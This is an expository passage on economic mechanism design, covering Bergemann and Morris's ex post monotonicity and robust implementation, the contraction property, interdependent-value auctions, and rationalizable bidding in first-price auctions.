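Bergemann and Morris give a general condition for removing bad ex post equilibria, which they call ex post monotonicity. It extends a condition that the economist Eric Maskin found for agents who know each other's types. Let f be the social choice function. A deception α specifies a report α_i(θ_i) for each payoff type of each agent, so the outcome at θ is f(α(θ)) instead of f(θ). Ex post monotonicity requires that, for every deception that changes the outcome at some profile, there be an agent i, a profile θ and an outcome y such that

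u_i(y, θ) > u_i(f(α(θ)), θ)

and, for every payoff type θ_i′ that agent i might have,

u_i(f(θ_i′, α_−i(θ_−i)), (θ_i′, α_−i(θ_−i))) ≥ u_i(y, (θ_i′, α_−i(θ_−i))).

Agent i is a potential whistle-blower, and y is her reward. The first inequality means that she would rather have y than go along with the deception. The second prevents false alarms by ensuring that, if the others had the types they report, no type of agent i would prefer y to the outcome she gets by being honest.

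In the common-interest example, suppose both agents always lie. When both have type L, this deception leads to d, which gives a payoff of 1, and the designer can offer agent 1 outcome a, which gives her a payoff of 3. If agent 2's report of H were true, agent 1 would already get 3 by being honest, so she would have no reason to raise a false alarm.

The condition is necessary for full implementation in ex post equilibrium. Suppose a mechanism has only good ex post equilibria, and take one of them. Now let each agent play what her equilibrium strategy prescribes for type α_i(θ_i) instead of her real type θ_i. If this changes the outcome at some profile, the new strategies cannot be an equilibrium, so at some profile θ an agent i has a better message. Let y be the outcome when she sends it, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because the original strategies are an equilibrium,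 so the same message cannot be profitable when the others really have the types they are imitating.

With three or more agents, ex post monotonicity is also sufficient if truth-telling is an ex post equilibrium of the direct mechanism and the environment is "economic". An environment is economic if, whatever the outcome, at least two agents would each prefer some other outcome. The proof uses a mechanism in which each agent reports her type, decides whether to raise an alarm, names an outcome and picks a number from 1 to the number of agents.

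- If nobody raises an alarm, the mechanism follows the reports.
- If exactly one agent does, she gets the outcome she named, provided it could not tempt her to raise a false alarm. Otherwise the mechanism follows the reports.
- If two or more do, the sum of all the numbers determines whose named outcome the mechanism chooses.

If one agent raised an alarm in equilibrium, any other agent could raise one too and pick the number that makes her own choice win. All the others must therefore already have their favourite outcome, which is impossible in an economic environment. So nobody raises an alarm in equilibrium, and ex post monotonicity ensures that any harmful deception would give somebody a reason to raise one.

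The proof covers only pure strategies. If everybody raises an alarm and picks a number at random, each agent has the same chance of being selected whatever she does. If her favourite outcome is the same at every type profile, she can name it and would gain nothing by changing her strategy. In their later work on direct mechanisms, Bergemann and Morris acknowledge that many researchers find elaborate mechanisms like this one impractical.

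### Auctions with two and three bidders

In *Ex post implementation*, Bergemann and Morris (2008) show that the single-object auction with interdependent values satisfies ex post monotonicity but not Maskin's condition. More generally, ex post monotonicity holds under single crossing if the incentives for truth-telling are strict.

The difference comes from how well bidders can coordinate their lies. In the earlier auction with values θ₁ + θ₂/2 and θ₂ + θ₁/2, suppose the true types are 0.7 and 0.3, but the bidders report 0.6 and 0.4. Bidder 1 still wins but pays 0.6 instead of 0.45. If the bidders know each other's types, the designer cannot reward either of them for exposing the lie without also tempting that bidder to allege a lie when the reports are true. Bidder 1 would like a lower price, but she would like it just as much if the reports were true. Bidder 2 values the item at 0.65 and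 would value it at 0.7 if the reports were true, so any price low enough to make him want to buy it now would also make him want to buy it then.

When each bidder knows only her own type, bidder 2 must also report 0.4 when bidder 1 has other types. If bidder 1 has type 0.35 and reports it honestly, bidder 2 wins and pays 0.525 for an item worth 0.475 to him. He would have done better to report his true type of 0.3.

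The sufficiency theorem, which requires at least three agents, allows a designer to remove the inefficient pure ex post equilibria. With only two bidders, Birulin's result rules out full implementation of efficiency.

In the generalised Vickrey auction, a third bidder can upset some of the bad equilibria without any extra messages. Suppose types lie between 0 and 1, bidder 1 always reports 1, and everyone else reports 0. With two bidders, this is an ex post equilibrium. Bidder 2 could win only by reporting 1, and would then pay 1.5, the most the item could be worth to him.

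With a third bidder, each bidder's value is her own type plus half the sum of the others' types. If bidder 2 reports 1 and wins, he still pays 1.5, because bidder 3's report of 0 adds nothing to the price. But if all three have type 1, the item is worth 2 to him, so he would regret reporting 0 and the equilibrium no longer holds.

The corresponding equilibria with a threshold fail for the same reason. Suppose bidders report truthfully if their type is at least 0.5, and otherwise bidder 1 reports 0.5 and the others report 0. If all three have type 0.45, bidder 2 could report slightly more than 0.5 and pay 0.75 for an item worth 0.9 to him. With private values, bidder 3's lie does not make the item a bargain for bidder 2, so these remain equilibria with any number of bidders. Interdependence helps here, but Bergemann and Morris find that it must not be too strong if bad equilibria are to be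 removed under all beliefs.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

Ex post monotonicity can hold even when no mechanism makes every Bayesian equilibrium good. Bergemann and Morris show this with three agents, each of whom has payoff type L or H. The designer wants outcome a if all three have type L, b if only two do, c if only one does, and d if none does. The agents again have the same interests over these outcomes. Outcome a gives each agent a payoff of 1 when right and 0 when wrong. Each of the other outcomes gives, say, 0.1 when right and −1 when wrong.

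Suppose everybody reports L, so the outcome is always a. This is not an ex post equilibrium, because whenever a is wrong, someone would regret not having helped to bring about the right outcome. But suppose each agent believes that the others' types are independent and equally likely to be L or H. An agent with type H knows that a is wrong, but not which outcome is right. Her best guess is c, which is right half the time and gives her an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.45, so she is better off staying silent and getting 0. The others' reports contain no information, so the designer cannot choose a better reward for her.

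The example includes three more outcomes, each one agent's favourite at every profile. These outcomes make the environment economic, so the designer can fully implement her goal in ex post equilibrium. But they are useless as rewards, because an agent would raise a false alarm to get her favourite.

In another of Bergemann and Morris's examples, ex post monotonicity fails, but the corresponding Bayesian condition holds for every common prior over payoff types. Each of three agents has type 0 or 1, and the designer wants an outcome that matches their types, such as 011 when agent 1 has type 0 and the others have type 1. The matching outcome gives every agent a payoff of 1, but so does its opposite (100 in this case), so it is an ex post equilibrium for everyone to lie.

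When all three agents have type 0 and lie, agent 1 prefers only outcomes 010 and 001 to 111. But if agent 1 has type 0 and the others really have type 1, she also prefers both to the right outcome, 011, so she would raise a false alarm.

A designer who knows agent 1's beliefs can get around this. She can offer the reward only when the others both report 1, and otherwise treat an alarm as a report that agent 1 has type 1. When agent 1 has type 0, a false alarm then yields, say, 1.1 if the others both have type 1 and nothing otherwise. Agent 1 won't raise a false alarm unless she is at least 91 percent sure that both have type 1, and in that case the designer can use a different reward. A designer who doesn't know these beliefs cannot tell which reward to offer.

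So for a given type space, neither kind of full implementation is always easier. But if the Bayesian condition holds on every common-prior type space, ex post monotonicity must hold too. The paradox largely disappears with private values. If honesty is strictly better than any lie whatever the others do, truth-telling is the only equilibrium of either kind.

### What the revelation principle leaves out

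The revelation principle carries over only one equilibrium of the original mechanism. The direct mechanism may also have bad equilibria that the original did not, so the principle does not make extra messages unnecessary.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, considers a designer who assigns each mechanism a value that depends continuously on her payoffs in its equilibria and lies between the worst and the best of them. He shows that she can restrict herself to truthful direct mechanisms without loss in every environment only if she is fully optimistic, always valuing a mechanism at her payoff in its best equilibrium. This is true even if she considers only environments with private values and independent types.

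In one of Whitmeyer's examples, two agents each have type 0 or 1, and the designer wants a different outcome for each of the four pairs of types. The agents get 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies, so both lying is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism. The designer can give each agent a third message, with new outcomes chosen so that sending it is strictly better than lying. Once nobody lies, telling the truth is strictly better than sending the third message, so only the truthful equilibrium remains.

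A direct mechanism cannot do this because it has only four pairs of reports, and all four are needed to give the right outcomes at the four pairs of types. That leaves none for a new outcome. Bergemann and Morris's common-interest example needed an extra message for the same reason.

The principle becomes even less reliable if the designer doesn't know which prior the agents share. Whitmeyer considers a set of possible priors that each give every type profile positive probability. If the set contains more than one prior and at least two agents have more than one type, there are environments in which direct mechanisms that are truthful under all the priors do worse than other mechanisms. This holds even if the designer expects the best equilibrium under the best prior. An agent of a given type may prefer to tell the truth under one prior and lie under another, and reporting only her payoff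 type doesn't reveal which prior she holds.

A designer who knows the prior can use money to avoid relying on optimism about which equilibrium the agents will play. Whitmeyer shows this for private values, independent types, and payoffs that are linear in money. Given any equilibrium of any mechanism, the designer can use bets between the agents to construct a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful and gives her a payoff as close as she likes to the original one.

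Suppose two agents each have type 0 or 1 with equal probability. Agent 1 receives k if their reports match and pays k if they differ, while agent 2 has the opposite bet. Against an honest opponent, either report breaks even on average. But if agent 2 reports 1 too often, agent 1 gains by reporting 1 as well, which gives agent 2 a reason to report 0. If the stakes are high enough, and much higher for one agent than for the other, both agents report each type about half the time in every equilibrium. With private values and independent types, each agent then has the same incentives as if the other were honest, so she prefers to tell the truth.

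But these bets depend on the prior. If type 1 actually has probability 0.6 and agent 2 reports honestly, agent 1 gains 0.2k on average by reporting 1 and loses 0.2k by reporting 0. The high stakes that removed the bad equilibria now give her a strong reason to lie when her type is 0.

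## Requiring every equilibrium under every belief to agree

Bets between agents can remove bad equilibria, but only if the designer knows the prior. If she knows nothing about beliefs, she needs a mechanism in which every equilibrium on every type space gives the desired outcome, a requirement called robust implementation. Checking this directly seems infeasible because there are infinitely many type spaces, and each may have many equilibria. Bergemann and Morris instead use a calculation that involves only payoff types.

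### Deleting messages that are never a best response

A mechanism turns messages m into an outcome g(m). The procedure starts with a list of all the messages that each payoff type of each agent could send. The first round removes every message that is not a best response to any belief about the others' payoff types and messages. The next round does the same, but allows only beliefs in which each type of each rival sends a message that is still on that type's list.

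In symbols, if S_iᵏ(θ_i) is the list after k rounds, a message m_i stays on it in the next round if there is some probability distribution λ over the others' types and messages, with every m_j in S_jᵏ(θ_j), such that

Σ λ(θ_−i, m_−i) · u_i(g(m_i, m_−i), θ) ≥ Σ λ(θ_−i, m_−i) · u_i(g(m_i′, m_−i), θ)

for every alternative message m_i′. The messages that survive every round are rationalizable for that payoff type.

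A message is rationalizable for a payoff type exactly when an agent with that payoff type sends it in some equilibrium on some type space. Equilibrium messages survive the iterated elimination of messages that are never best responses. Each is a best response to a belief that the other agents send equilibrium messages, so no equilibrium message can be the first one eliminated.

For the converse, we build a type space from the lists. Each agent has one type for every pair of a payoff type and a surviving message, and that type holds a belief that makes the message a best response. It is therefore an equilibrium for every agent to send the message in her type's pair. The groups with different conventions in the common-interest example worked the same way, because an agent's group determined how she behaved without affecting her payoffs. Bergemann and Morris trace the argument to Adam Brandenburger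 and Eddie Dekel, who made it in 1987 for games of complete information.

Robust implementation therefore requires every combination of rationalizable messages to give the desired outcome. The designer then has to assume only that the players are rational and that this is common knowledge, not that they have found an equilibrium. This answers Chung and Ely's complaint that ex post equilibrium assumes a lot of coordination.

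### A public good with three users

Bergemann and Morris illustrate the procedure with their public-good example, in which truth-telling is an ex post equilibrium for every γ ≥ 0. There are I agents with types between 0 and 1. A quantity x of the good costs x²/2 and is worth (θ_i + γΣθ_j)·x to agent i, where the sum runs over the other agents. The efficient quantity is (1 + γ(I − 1)) times the sum of all the types. The designer provides this quantity on the basis of the reports θ′, and agent i pays

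(1 + γ(I − 1)) · (γθ_i′Σθ_j′ + ½θ_i′²).

Leaving out the common factor 1 + γ(I − 1), agent i's payoff is

(θ_i + γΣθ_j)(θ_i′ + Σθ_j′) − γθ_i′Σθ_j′ − ½θ_i′².

Setting the derivative with respect to θ_i′ equal to zero gives her best reply:

θ_i′ = θ_i + γΣ(θ_j − θ_j′).

She tells the truth if she expects the others to. If γ is 0.4 and she thinks they understate their types by 0.5 in total, she overstates hers by 0.2 to partly compensate. If she is unsure, she uses the expected value of the sum. If the formula gives a number below 0, she reports 0, and if it gives a number above 1, she reports 1.

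No rival can misreport by more than 1, so in the first round every report that is more than γ(I − 1) away from the truth disappears. But then no rival misreports by more than γ(I − 1), so in the second round the limit becomes (γ(I − 1))². After k rounds it is (γ(I − 1))ᵏ. With three agents:

| Rounds | Largest possible lie, γ = 0.4 | Bound from the formula, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
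| 2 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.19 |
| 21 | 0.009 | 46 |

When γ is 0.4, only the truth survives in the end, but it takes 21 rounds to bring the largest remaining lie below 0.01. Each round assumes one more level of confidence in other people's rationality. With γ = 0.1, three rounds are enough.

When γ is 0.6, the bound is always above 1 and rules out nothing. Even a simple type space can then have a very bad equilibrium. Suppose an agent with type 0 is sure that both others have type 1, and an agent with type 1 is sure that both others have type 0. In this equilibrium, type 0 reports 1 and type 1 reports 0. An agent with type 0 expects the others to understate their types by 2 in total, so she would like to overstate hers by 1.2 and reports 1. An agent with type 1 would like to report −0.2, so she reports 0. If all three have type 0, nobody has any use for the good,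 but the designer provides 6.6 units of it.

If γ were 0.4, these lies would not be best replies to each other. Type 0 would report only 0.8 and type 1 would report 0.2. In reply to those reports, type 0 would report 0.64, and its reports would keep falling toward the truth with each further round of replies.

### Why other mechanisms do not help

With γ = 0.6, the designer cannot solve the problem by changing the rules. An agent with type 0 who is sure that both others have type 0.917 values each unit of the good at 0.6 × 2 × 0.917 = 1.1. An agent with type 1 who is sure that both others have type 0.083 values it at 1 + 0.6 × 2 × 0.083, which is also 1.1. These two agents rank all outcomes in the same way, so no mechanism can give them different incentives. The same is true of every type in between, if an agent with type θ_i is sure that each of the others has type

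½ + (½ − θ_i)/(γ(I − 1)).

In any finite mechanism, every message starts on every type's list. Suppose that after some round each agent still has a message that is on all her types' lists. Agent i may then believe that the others will send these common messages, and may also hold the belief about their types that makes the good worth 1.1 to her. Her best message is then the same for all her types, so they still have a message in common after the next round. So one combination of messages is rationalizable at every type profile. Since that combination leads to a single outcome, the designer can robustly implement only a constant social choice function.

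With γ = 0.4, the good is worth at most 0.8 per unit to type 0 and at least 1 to type 1, so a designer could tell them apart by offering each agent a unit at 0.9. Types 0 and 0.5 are harder to distinguish, because the good could be worth 0.7 to either. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust virtual implementation*, separate such types in stages. Types more than 0.8 apart choose differently whatever they believe. The designer can then offer each agent further choices that count only if the others made particular earlier choices. Those earlier choices confine each rival's type to a range of width 0.8, so the good's value to an agent of a given type can vary by only 0.4 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.64. Types more than 0.64 apart now choose differently too, and further stages separate the rest.

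### The contraction property

The example generalises to settings where each agent's preferences depend on the types only through a single number h_i(θ), which is continuous and increases with her own type. In the example, h_i(θ) is θ_i + γΣθ_j. Preferences must also satisfy strict single crossing, which means that if an agent prefers one lottery to another at some value of h_i and is indifferent between them at a higher value, she strictly prefers the second lottery at all still higher values.

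Let β_i(θ_i) be a set of reports that type θ_i might make, including the truth. The contraction property requires that, whenever these sets contain any lies, there be an agent i, a type θ_i and a lie θ_i′ in β_i(θ_i) such that

θ_i − θ_i′ and h_i(θ_i, θ_−i) − h_i(θ_i′, θ_−i′)

have the same sign for all types θ_−i of the others and all reports θ_−i′ that β allows them. In other words, somebody must have a lie that the others' lies can never offset. In the public-good example, take the largest lie that anyone might tell and call its size c. The others' lies can shift h_i by at most γ(I − 1)c, so they cannot offset it if γ is less than 1/(I − 1).

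Bergemann and Morris prove that if the contraction property holds and truth-telling is a strict ex post equilibrium, the direct mechanism robustly implements the social choice function. Suppose some lies survived every round. By the contraction property, there is one of them, say an understatement θ_i′, that the others cannot offset. The h_i that the designer calculates from the reports is then always below its true value.

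Agent i would do better with a report slightly higher than θ_i′. If the others' reports were true, an agent of type θ_i′ would prefer to report θ_i′, and an agent of the slightly higher type would prefer the higher report. The preference between the two reports therefore switches somewhere between the two corresponding values of h_i. By single crossing, an agent whose h_i is above the switching point prefers the outcome of the higher report, and agent i's true h_i is above it if the change in her report is small enough. So the lie was not a best response and could not have survived.

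The converse theorem covers all mechanisms with compact message sets, including those with extra messages. It assumes that outcomes may include lotteries and that the social choice function is responsive, meaning that any change in an agent's type changes the outcome for some types of the other agents. Under these assumptions, robust implementation requires both strict ex post incentives and the contraction property. Bergemann and Morris do not know whether the contraction property is still necessary without lotteries, except in direct mechanisms with a continuous social choice function.

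Extra messages removed bad ex post equilibria in the common-interest example, but they do not help achieve robust implementation in these settings. If all agents have the same interests, γ is 1 and the contraction property fails for any number of agents.

The weights may also differ between agents. If h_i(θ) = θ_i + Σγ_ij θ_j, the contraction property holds exactly when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute values |γ_ij|, with zeros on the diagonal, is less than 1. Let c_j be the size of agent j's largest lie. The property requires that, whenever these sizes are not all zero, some agent's c_i be larger than Σ|γ_ij|c_j. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 or more, its eigenvector gives sizes for which no agent's c_i is larger than this sum, so the lies can all sustain one another.

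With two agents, the eigenvalue is the square root of γ₁₂ × γ₂₁, so the property can hold even if agent 1 cares twice as much about agent 2's type as about her own. For example, if γ₁₂ = 2 and γ₂₁ = 0.3, the eigenvalue is about 0.77. Agent 2 never lies by more than 0.3, so agent 1 never lies by more than 0.6, which in turn limits agent 2's lie to 0.18, and so on.

How large γ is likely to be depends on why values are interdependent. Suppose an agent's value is the sum of a common part and a private part, and she sees only a noisy signal of this sum. Other agents' signals then help her estimate the common part. Bergemann and Morris calculate the weights on the signals for two agents and normal distributions. If the common part, the private part and the noise all have the same variance, extending their calculation to I agents gives γ = 1/(I + 3), which is always below the limit. But if there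 are three agents and the private part has a tenth of the variance of each of the other two, γ is about 0.71, above the limit of 0.5.

One can object that this story requires everyone to know the distribution of the signals, the kind of assumption robust implementation is supposed to avoid. Bergemann and Morris reply that agents could have any further information about each other's signals, as long as that information would not affect their values once all the signals were known. They admit this is a stark assumption.

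### The gap in auctions

In an auction where the item is worth θ_i + γΣθ_j to bidder i, truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium of the generalised Vickrey auction whenever γ is at most 1. The winner pays the highest rival report plus γ times the sum of the rival reports. The incentives are not strict, because a winner's payoff doesn't depend on how far her report is above the others. Bergemann and Morris therefore change the rule so that, with a small probability ε, the seller ignores the ranking and gives the item to bidder i with probability θ_i′/I. With suitable payments, the best reply is then the same as in the public-good example, and only truthful reporting survives if γ is less than 1/(I − 1).

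| Number of bidders | Truth is an ex post equilibrium | Truth is the only rationalizable report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | γ ≤ 1 | γ < 1 |
| 3 | γ ≤ 1 | γ < 0.5 |
| 5 | γ ≤ 1 | γ < 0.25 |
| 11 | γ ≤ 1 | γ < 0.1 |

With three bidders and γ = 0.6, the equilibrium in which everyone lies reappears. A bidder with type 0 who is sure that her rivals have type 1 and will report 0 expects to get an item worth 1.2 for nothing, so she reports 1. A bidder with type 1 who is sure that her rivals have type 0 and will report 1 would have to pay 2.2 to win an item worth 1, so she reports 0. If the types are actually 1, 0 and 0, one of the bidders with type 0 wins and pays 1.6 for an item that is worth 0.6 to her and 1 to bidder 1.

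This auction satisfies ex post monotonicity, so a designer could use alarms to remove every bad pure ex post equilibrium. But any finite mechanism she used would still have a bad equilibrium on some type space.

### Deleting weakly dominated reports

Chung and Ely found the same limit earlier, in a paper first circulated in 2000. They keep the generalised Vickrey auction unchanged and repeatedly delete reports that are weakly dominated given the rivals' remaining reports, whatever the types.

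Consider two bidders with γ = 0.5, so that the winner pays 1.5 times the lower report. To a bidder with type θ, the item is worth at least θ, so she always gains by beating a rival report below θ/1.5. A report of less than 0.667θ is therefore weakly dominated. A rival who reports r can now have a type of at most 1.5r, so the item is worth at most θ + 0.75r to her. If r is above 1.333θ, this is less than the price of 1.5r, so she should not report more than 1.333θ. The argument continues in the same way:

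| Step | What the remaining reports imply about a rival who reports r | Reports deleted for type θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | Below 0.667θ |
| 2 | His type is at most 1.5r | Above 1.333θ |
| 3 | His type is at least 0.75r | Below 0.889θ |
| 4 | His type is at most 1.125r | Above 1.067θ |

Both limits converge to the true type. This removes the inefficient equilibrium in which bidder 1 had type 0.42 but reported 0.54, and beat bidder 2, who had type 0.58 but reported 0.46. Step 3 removes bidder 2's report and step 4 removes bidder 1's. Chung and Ely note that similar equilibria with smaller lies can survive any given number of steps, but none survives them all.

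For two bidders, they prove that ordinary single crossing is enough, even if values are not linear and the seller has several identical units. The result of deleting weakly dominated strategies can depend on the order of deletion, but they show that any order leads to the efficient outcome if it does not put off a deletion indefinitely.

With three or more bidders and symmetric linear values, the procedure works in the generalised Vickrey auction only if γ is less than 1/(I − 1). Suppose there are three bidders and γ is 0.6. For a bidder with type θ, the first step deletes reports below θ/2.2, so a rival who reports a low r may have a type as high as 2.2r. If both rivals report r, the item may be worth θ + 2.64r to her, and she would pay only 2.2r for it, so she has no reason to avoid winning. By Chung and Ely's argument, the procedure never deletes a report of 0.46 by a bidder with type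 1 or a report of 0.54 by a bidder with type 0, so the bidder with the lower type can win.

Chung and Ely left open whether a mechanism with other messages could do better, because the revelation principle does not hold for this procedure. In one of their examples, no direct mechanism works, but a mechanism with a third message does, much as in Whitmeyer's example. Bergemann and Morris have since settled the question for auctions by showing that if γ is at least 1/(I − 1), no finite or compact mechanism implements a non-constant social choice function through repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies.

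### Accepting approximately the right outcome

A designer might be satisfied if every equilibrium gave the desired outcome with probability close to 1, which economists call virtual implementation. When everyone knows the prior, this makes her task much easier. Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima showed that she can then virtually implement almost any social choice function with the right incentives. In the auction, she could usually achieve approximate efficiency for any γ up to 1. If types are independent, for example, a bidder with a higher type always expects a higher value, so the designer can tell the types apart by what they are willing to pay.

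The concession helps much less when implementation must hold under all beliefs. Bergemann and Morris show that robust virtual implementation requires ex post incentive compatibility and a condition they call robust measurability, under which the social choice function must treat two types alike if no mechanism is guaranteed to separate them. These conditions are also sufficient if the designer can give each agent a small reward that does not benefit the others. In settings with a single number h_i, robust measurability amounts to the contraction property, so the limit on γ does not change. The designer's only gain is that ex post incentives no longer have to be strict, which is why a small change to the generalised Vickrey auction was enough.

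### Assuming a common prior

The equilibrium in which everyone lies depends on beliefs that no common prior could produce. For instance, if the types are 0, 1 and 1, agents 2 and 3 are each certain that the other has type 0. A designer might therefore assume that the agents share a prior without assuming that she knows it. Bergemann and Morris show that every equilibrium on every common-prior type space gives the right outcome in the public-good example when γ is between 0 and 1, even if γ exceeds the limit of 1/(I − 1).

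The best reply explains why. Let δ_i = θ_i′ − θ_i be agent i's lie. Her best reply is to set δ_i equal to −γ times her expectation of the others' total lie. Multiply both sides by δ_i and take the average over all types under the common prior, which gives

E[δ_i²] = −γ Σ E[δ_i δ_j],

where the sum runs over the other agents. Adding these equations for all agents and rearranging,

(1 − γ) · Σ E[δ_i²] = −γ · E[(Σ δ_i)²].

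The left side cannot be negative and the right side cannot be positive, so both are zero and nobody lies. If some agents want to report a number below 0 or above 1, the left side is at most the right side, so the conclusion is the same. Without a common prior, agents i and j may disagree about the average of δ_iδ_j, so one cannot combine their equations. At γ = 1, it follows only that the lies cancel out.

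A common prior does not help if γ is negative, so that a higher type for one agent lowers the good's value to the others. Bergemann and Morris (2008) point out in *The Role of the Common Prior in Robust Implementation* that lies then reinforce each other instead of offsetting each other. Suppose γ is −0.6, everyone knows that all three agents have type 0.5, and the rules give the same best-reply formula. If the others report 1, each agent would like to report 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so everyone reporting 1 is an equilibrium.

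Even with a positive γ, the common prior helps only if the agents play an equilibrium. If everyone knows that all three types are 0.5 and γ is 0.6, truth-telling is the only equilibrium, but any report from 0 to 1 is rationalizable. An agent may report 1 because she expects the others to report too little, and they may do so because they expect others to report too much.

An open auction can resolve some of this uncertainty. Bergemann and Morris (2007), in *An Ascending Auction for Independent Values*, study a version of the generalised Vickrey auction in which the price rises step by step. If the bidders know each other's payoff types, backward induction leads only to the almost efficient allocation, even when the sealed version has many rationalizable outcomes. This result supports using open auctions among such bidders, but it doesn't show that they would work as well when bidders are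 unsure of each other's types.

### Knowing a little about beliefs

The designer may know only part of what the agents believe. Bergemann and Morris discuss an approach by Artemov and colleagues, in which everyone knows that each agent's beliefs about the others' payoff types belong to a certain set. Suppose every agent's belief puts weight 1 − δ on the uniform distribution and weight δ on anything else. Only the second part can vary between agents, so the condition for separating all types becomes γδ < 1/(I − 1).

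With three agents and γ = 0.6, this holds for any δ below 0.83, so the beliefs need to share only about a sixth of their weight. If δ is 0.8, the good is worth at most 1.08 to type 0 and at least 1.12 to type 1, so the two types can no longer have the same preferences. The designer can then virtually implement any social choice function that gives agents the right incentives under these beliefs.

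Mariann Ollár and Antonio Penta (2017) developed another method, which Makihara (2026) describes in *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*. They assume that agents agree on the expected value of some function of the others' types, even if they disagree about everything else. They call this a moment condition and use it to adjust the payments so that agents have less reason to respond to each other's lies.

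The public-good example with three agents and γ = 0.6 shows how such an adjustment can work. Suppose every agent, whatever her own type, expects the others' types to average 0.5 and so to add up to 1. The designer can then replace the others' reported total, Σθ_j′, with 1 in the formula for agent i's payment. Her best reply becomes

θ_i′ = θ_i + γ · (her expectation of Σθ_j − 1) = θ_i.

Her only best reply is now to tell the truth, whatever she expects the others to report. However, truth-telling is no longer an ex post equilibrium. If the agents actually expect the others' types to average 0.7, each overstates her own type by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Under the original payments, an agent with this expectation would have had no reason to lie, as long as she thought the others were honest.

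### Agents who know about each other

In Makihara's own model, a principal wants to give a good to the agent with the highest valuation, as when a company promotes its most productive employee. The model relies on each agent knowing her neighbours' valuations in a network as well as her own. There are no payments. If agent i receives the good, it is worth v_i to her and α_j·v_i to each other agent j, where α_j is between 0 and 1, so the other agents also benefit somewhat when the recipient has a high valuation. The principal can withhold part of the good.

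Suppose two agents value a good at 0.6 and 0.8, know each other's valuations, and each put weight α = 0.5 on the other's payoff. If they agree about who should get the good, that agent gets all of it. If both claim it, each gets a third and the principal destroys the rest. If each names the other, nobody gets anything. The agent with 0.8 does best to claim the good whatever the other does. The agent with 0.6 then gets 0.6/3 + 0.5 × 0.8/3 = 0.33 if she also claims it, but 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if she names the other agent. The only equilibrium outcome is therefore the efficient one, in which the agent with 0.8 gets the whole good.

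In a larger network, Makihara proves that a robustly efficient mechanism exists if and only if at least two agents are connected to everyone. An agent who cannot see somebody's valuation may be sure that this person has the highest and will get the good anyway. She then has no reason to be honest about the people she can see. This problem does not arise for two agents who can see everyone's valuation, and the principal can check their reports against each other.

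If the principal can also assume that agents avoid weakly dominated messages, one agent who is connected to everyone is enough. Makihara notes that few organisations have two such people but many have one, such as a supervisor. Truth-telling can be an ex post equilibrium of an efficient mechanism under the much weaker condition that every agent has at least one neighbour.

When no two agents know everyone, the principal can find the largest group in which two members know everyone in the group, and give the good to the member with the highest valuation. If that group includes 17 of a firm's 20 people, at most three people could value the good more than the recipient does.

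## First-price auctions when bidders' beliefs are unknown

A first-price auction has no ex post equilibrium. Someone who wants to predict the bids without knowing the bidders' beliefs can assume that the bidders are rational and nothing more, that they play an equilibrium but might have any information, or that they themselves guard against the worst case. As a benchmark, the bidder from the earlier example, who values a painting at 0.6, bids 0.30 in equilibrium against one rival whose value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

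### Assuming only rationality

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2000), in *Rationalizable Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, assume it is common knowledge that bidders maximise their expected profit and think any positive bid has some chance of winning. The bidders know the distribution of values but may be wrong about each other's strategies.

No such bidder bids her full value or more. For the bidder with value 0.6, the worst case is therefore a rival who always bids almost his full value. Even against him, a bid of 0.30 wins about 30 percent of the time and earns her 0.09 on average. She never bids above 0.51, because such a bid would earn less than 0.09 even if it were certain to win.

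Most bids below 0.51 survive this step. For example, she may think her rival bids almost his full value when it is low, but never more than 0.50. A bid of 0.50 then wins for certain and earns 0.10, while noticeably lower bids earn at most about 0.09.

For a bidder with value v, this step rules out bids above v − v²/4. But her rival won't bid above his own limit either, so her worst case improves slightly and her limit falls again. If her value is 0.6, the limit falls from 0.51 to 0.502, then to 0.501, and barely changes after that.

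There is no positive lower limit on her bid. If she thinks her rival bids a tenth of his value, her best bid is 0.10, which is certain to win. He might bid that little because he expects her to bid even less, and he might expect that because he thinks she has similarly low expectations of him. This chain of ever lower bids can continue forever because there is no lowest positive bid.

| Value | Equilibrium bid | Highest rationalizable bid | Least possible shading |
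|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | about 0.097 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | about 0.50 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.50 | about 0.69 | 31% |

Rationality alone thus allows a wide range of bids, though bidders with high values must still shade their bids substantially. Battigalli and Siniscalchi connect these results to laboratory experiments, in which most subjects bid more than the equilibrium predicts and those with low values deviate proportionally more. Economists often explain overbidding by risk aversion, but it could also come from differing beliefs about the other bidders. However, Battigalli and Siniscalchi concede that their theory doesn't explain why subjects with moderate or high values so rarely make very low bids.

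The seller's revenue in the first-price auction could be anywhere from almost zero to well above its equilibrium level of 1/3. In a second-price auction with private values, the same assumptions lead everyone to bid truthfully, so expected revenue is exactly 1/3. The revenue equivalence of the two formats therefore depends on bidders predicting each other's strategies correctly.

The range widens further if the bidders don't know the distribution of values. Suppose they know only that its density is at least c everywhere between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the remaining probability, 1 − c, is all on the highest value, and the first limit becomes v − cv²/4. With c = 0.5, the bidder with value 0.6 might bid up to 0.555 instead of 0.51.

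### When bids must be round numbers

In *Rationalizable outcomes of large private-value first-price discrete auctions*, Dekel and Wolinsky (2003) get a much sharper result from the same kind of reasoning. They assume that values and bids come from a finite list, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With enough bidders, the only rationalizable bid is the one just below the bidder's value, so a bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.5.

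The argument starts with bidders whose value is 1. Suppose the lowest bid that any of them might make is 0.5. A bidder who bids 0.5 can win only if all the others with value 1 do the same, and then they share the chance of winning. If there are at least eleven others, she earns at most 0.5/12, or about 0.04, on average. If she bid 0.9, she would win for certain and earn 0.1.

With few rivals of value 1, a bid of 0.5 might be better, but having so few becomes very unlikely as the number of bidders grows. Bidders with value 1 therefore bid 0.9. Bidders with value 0.9 can win only if nobody has value 1, so by the same reasoning they bid 0.8, and so on for lower values.

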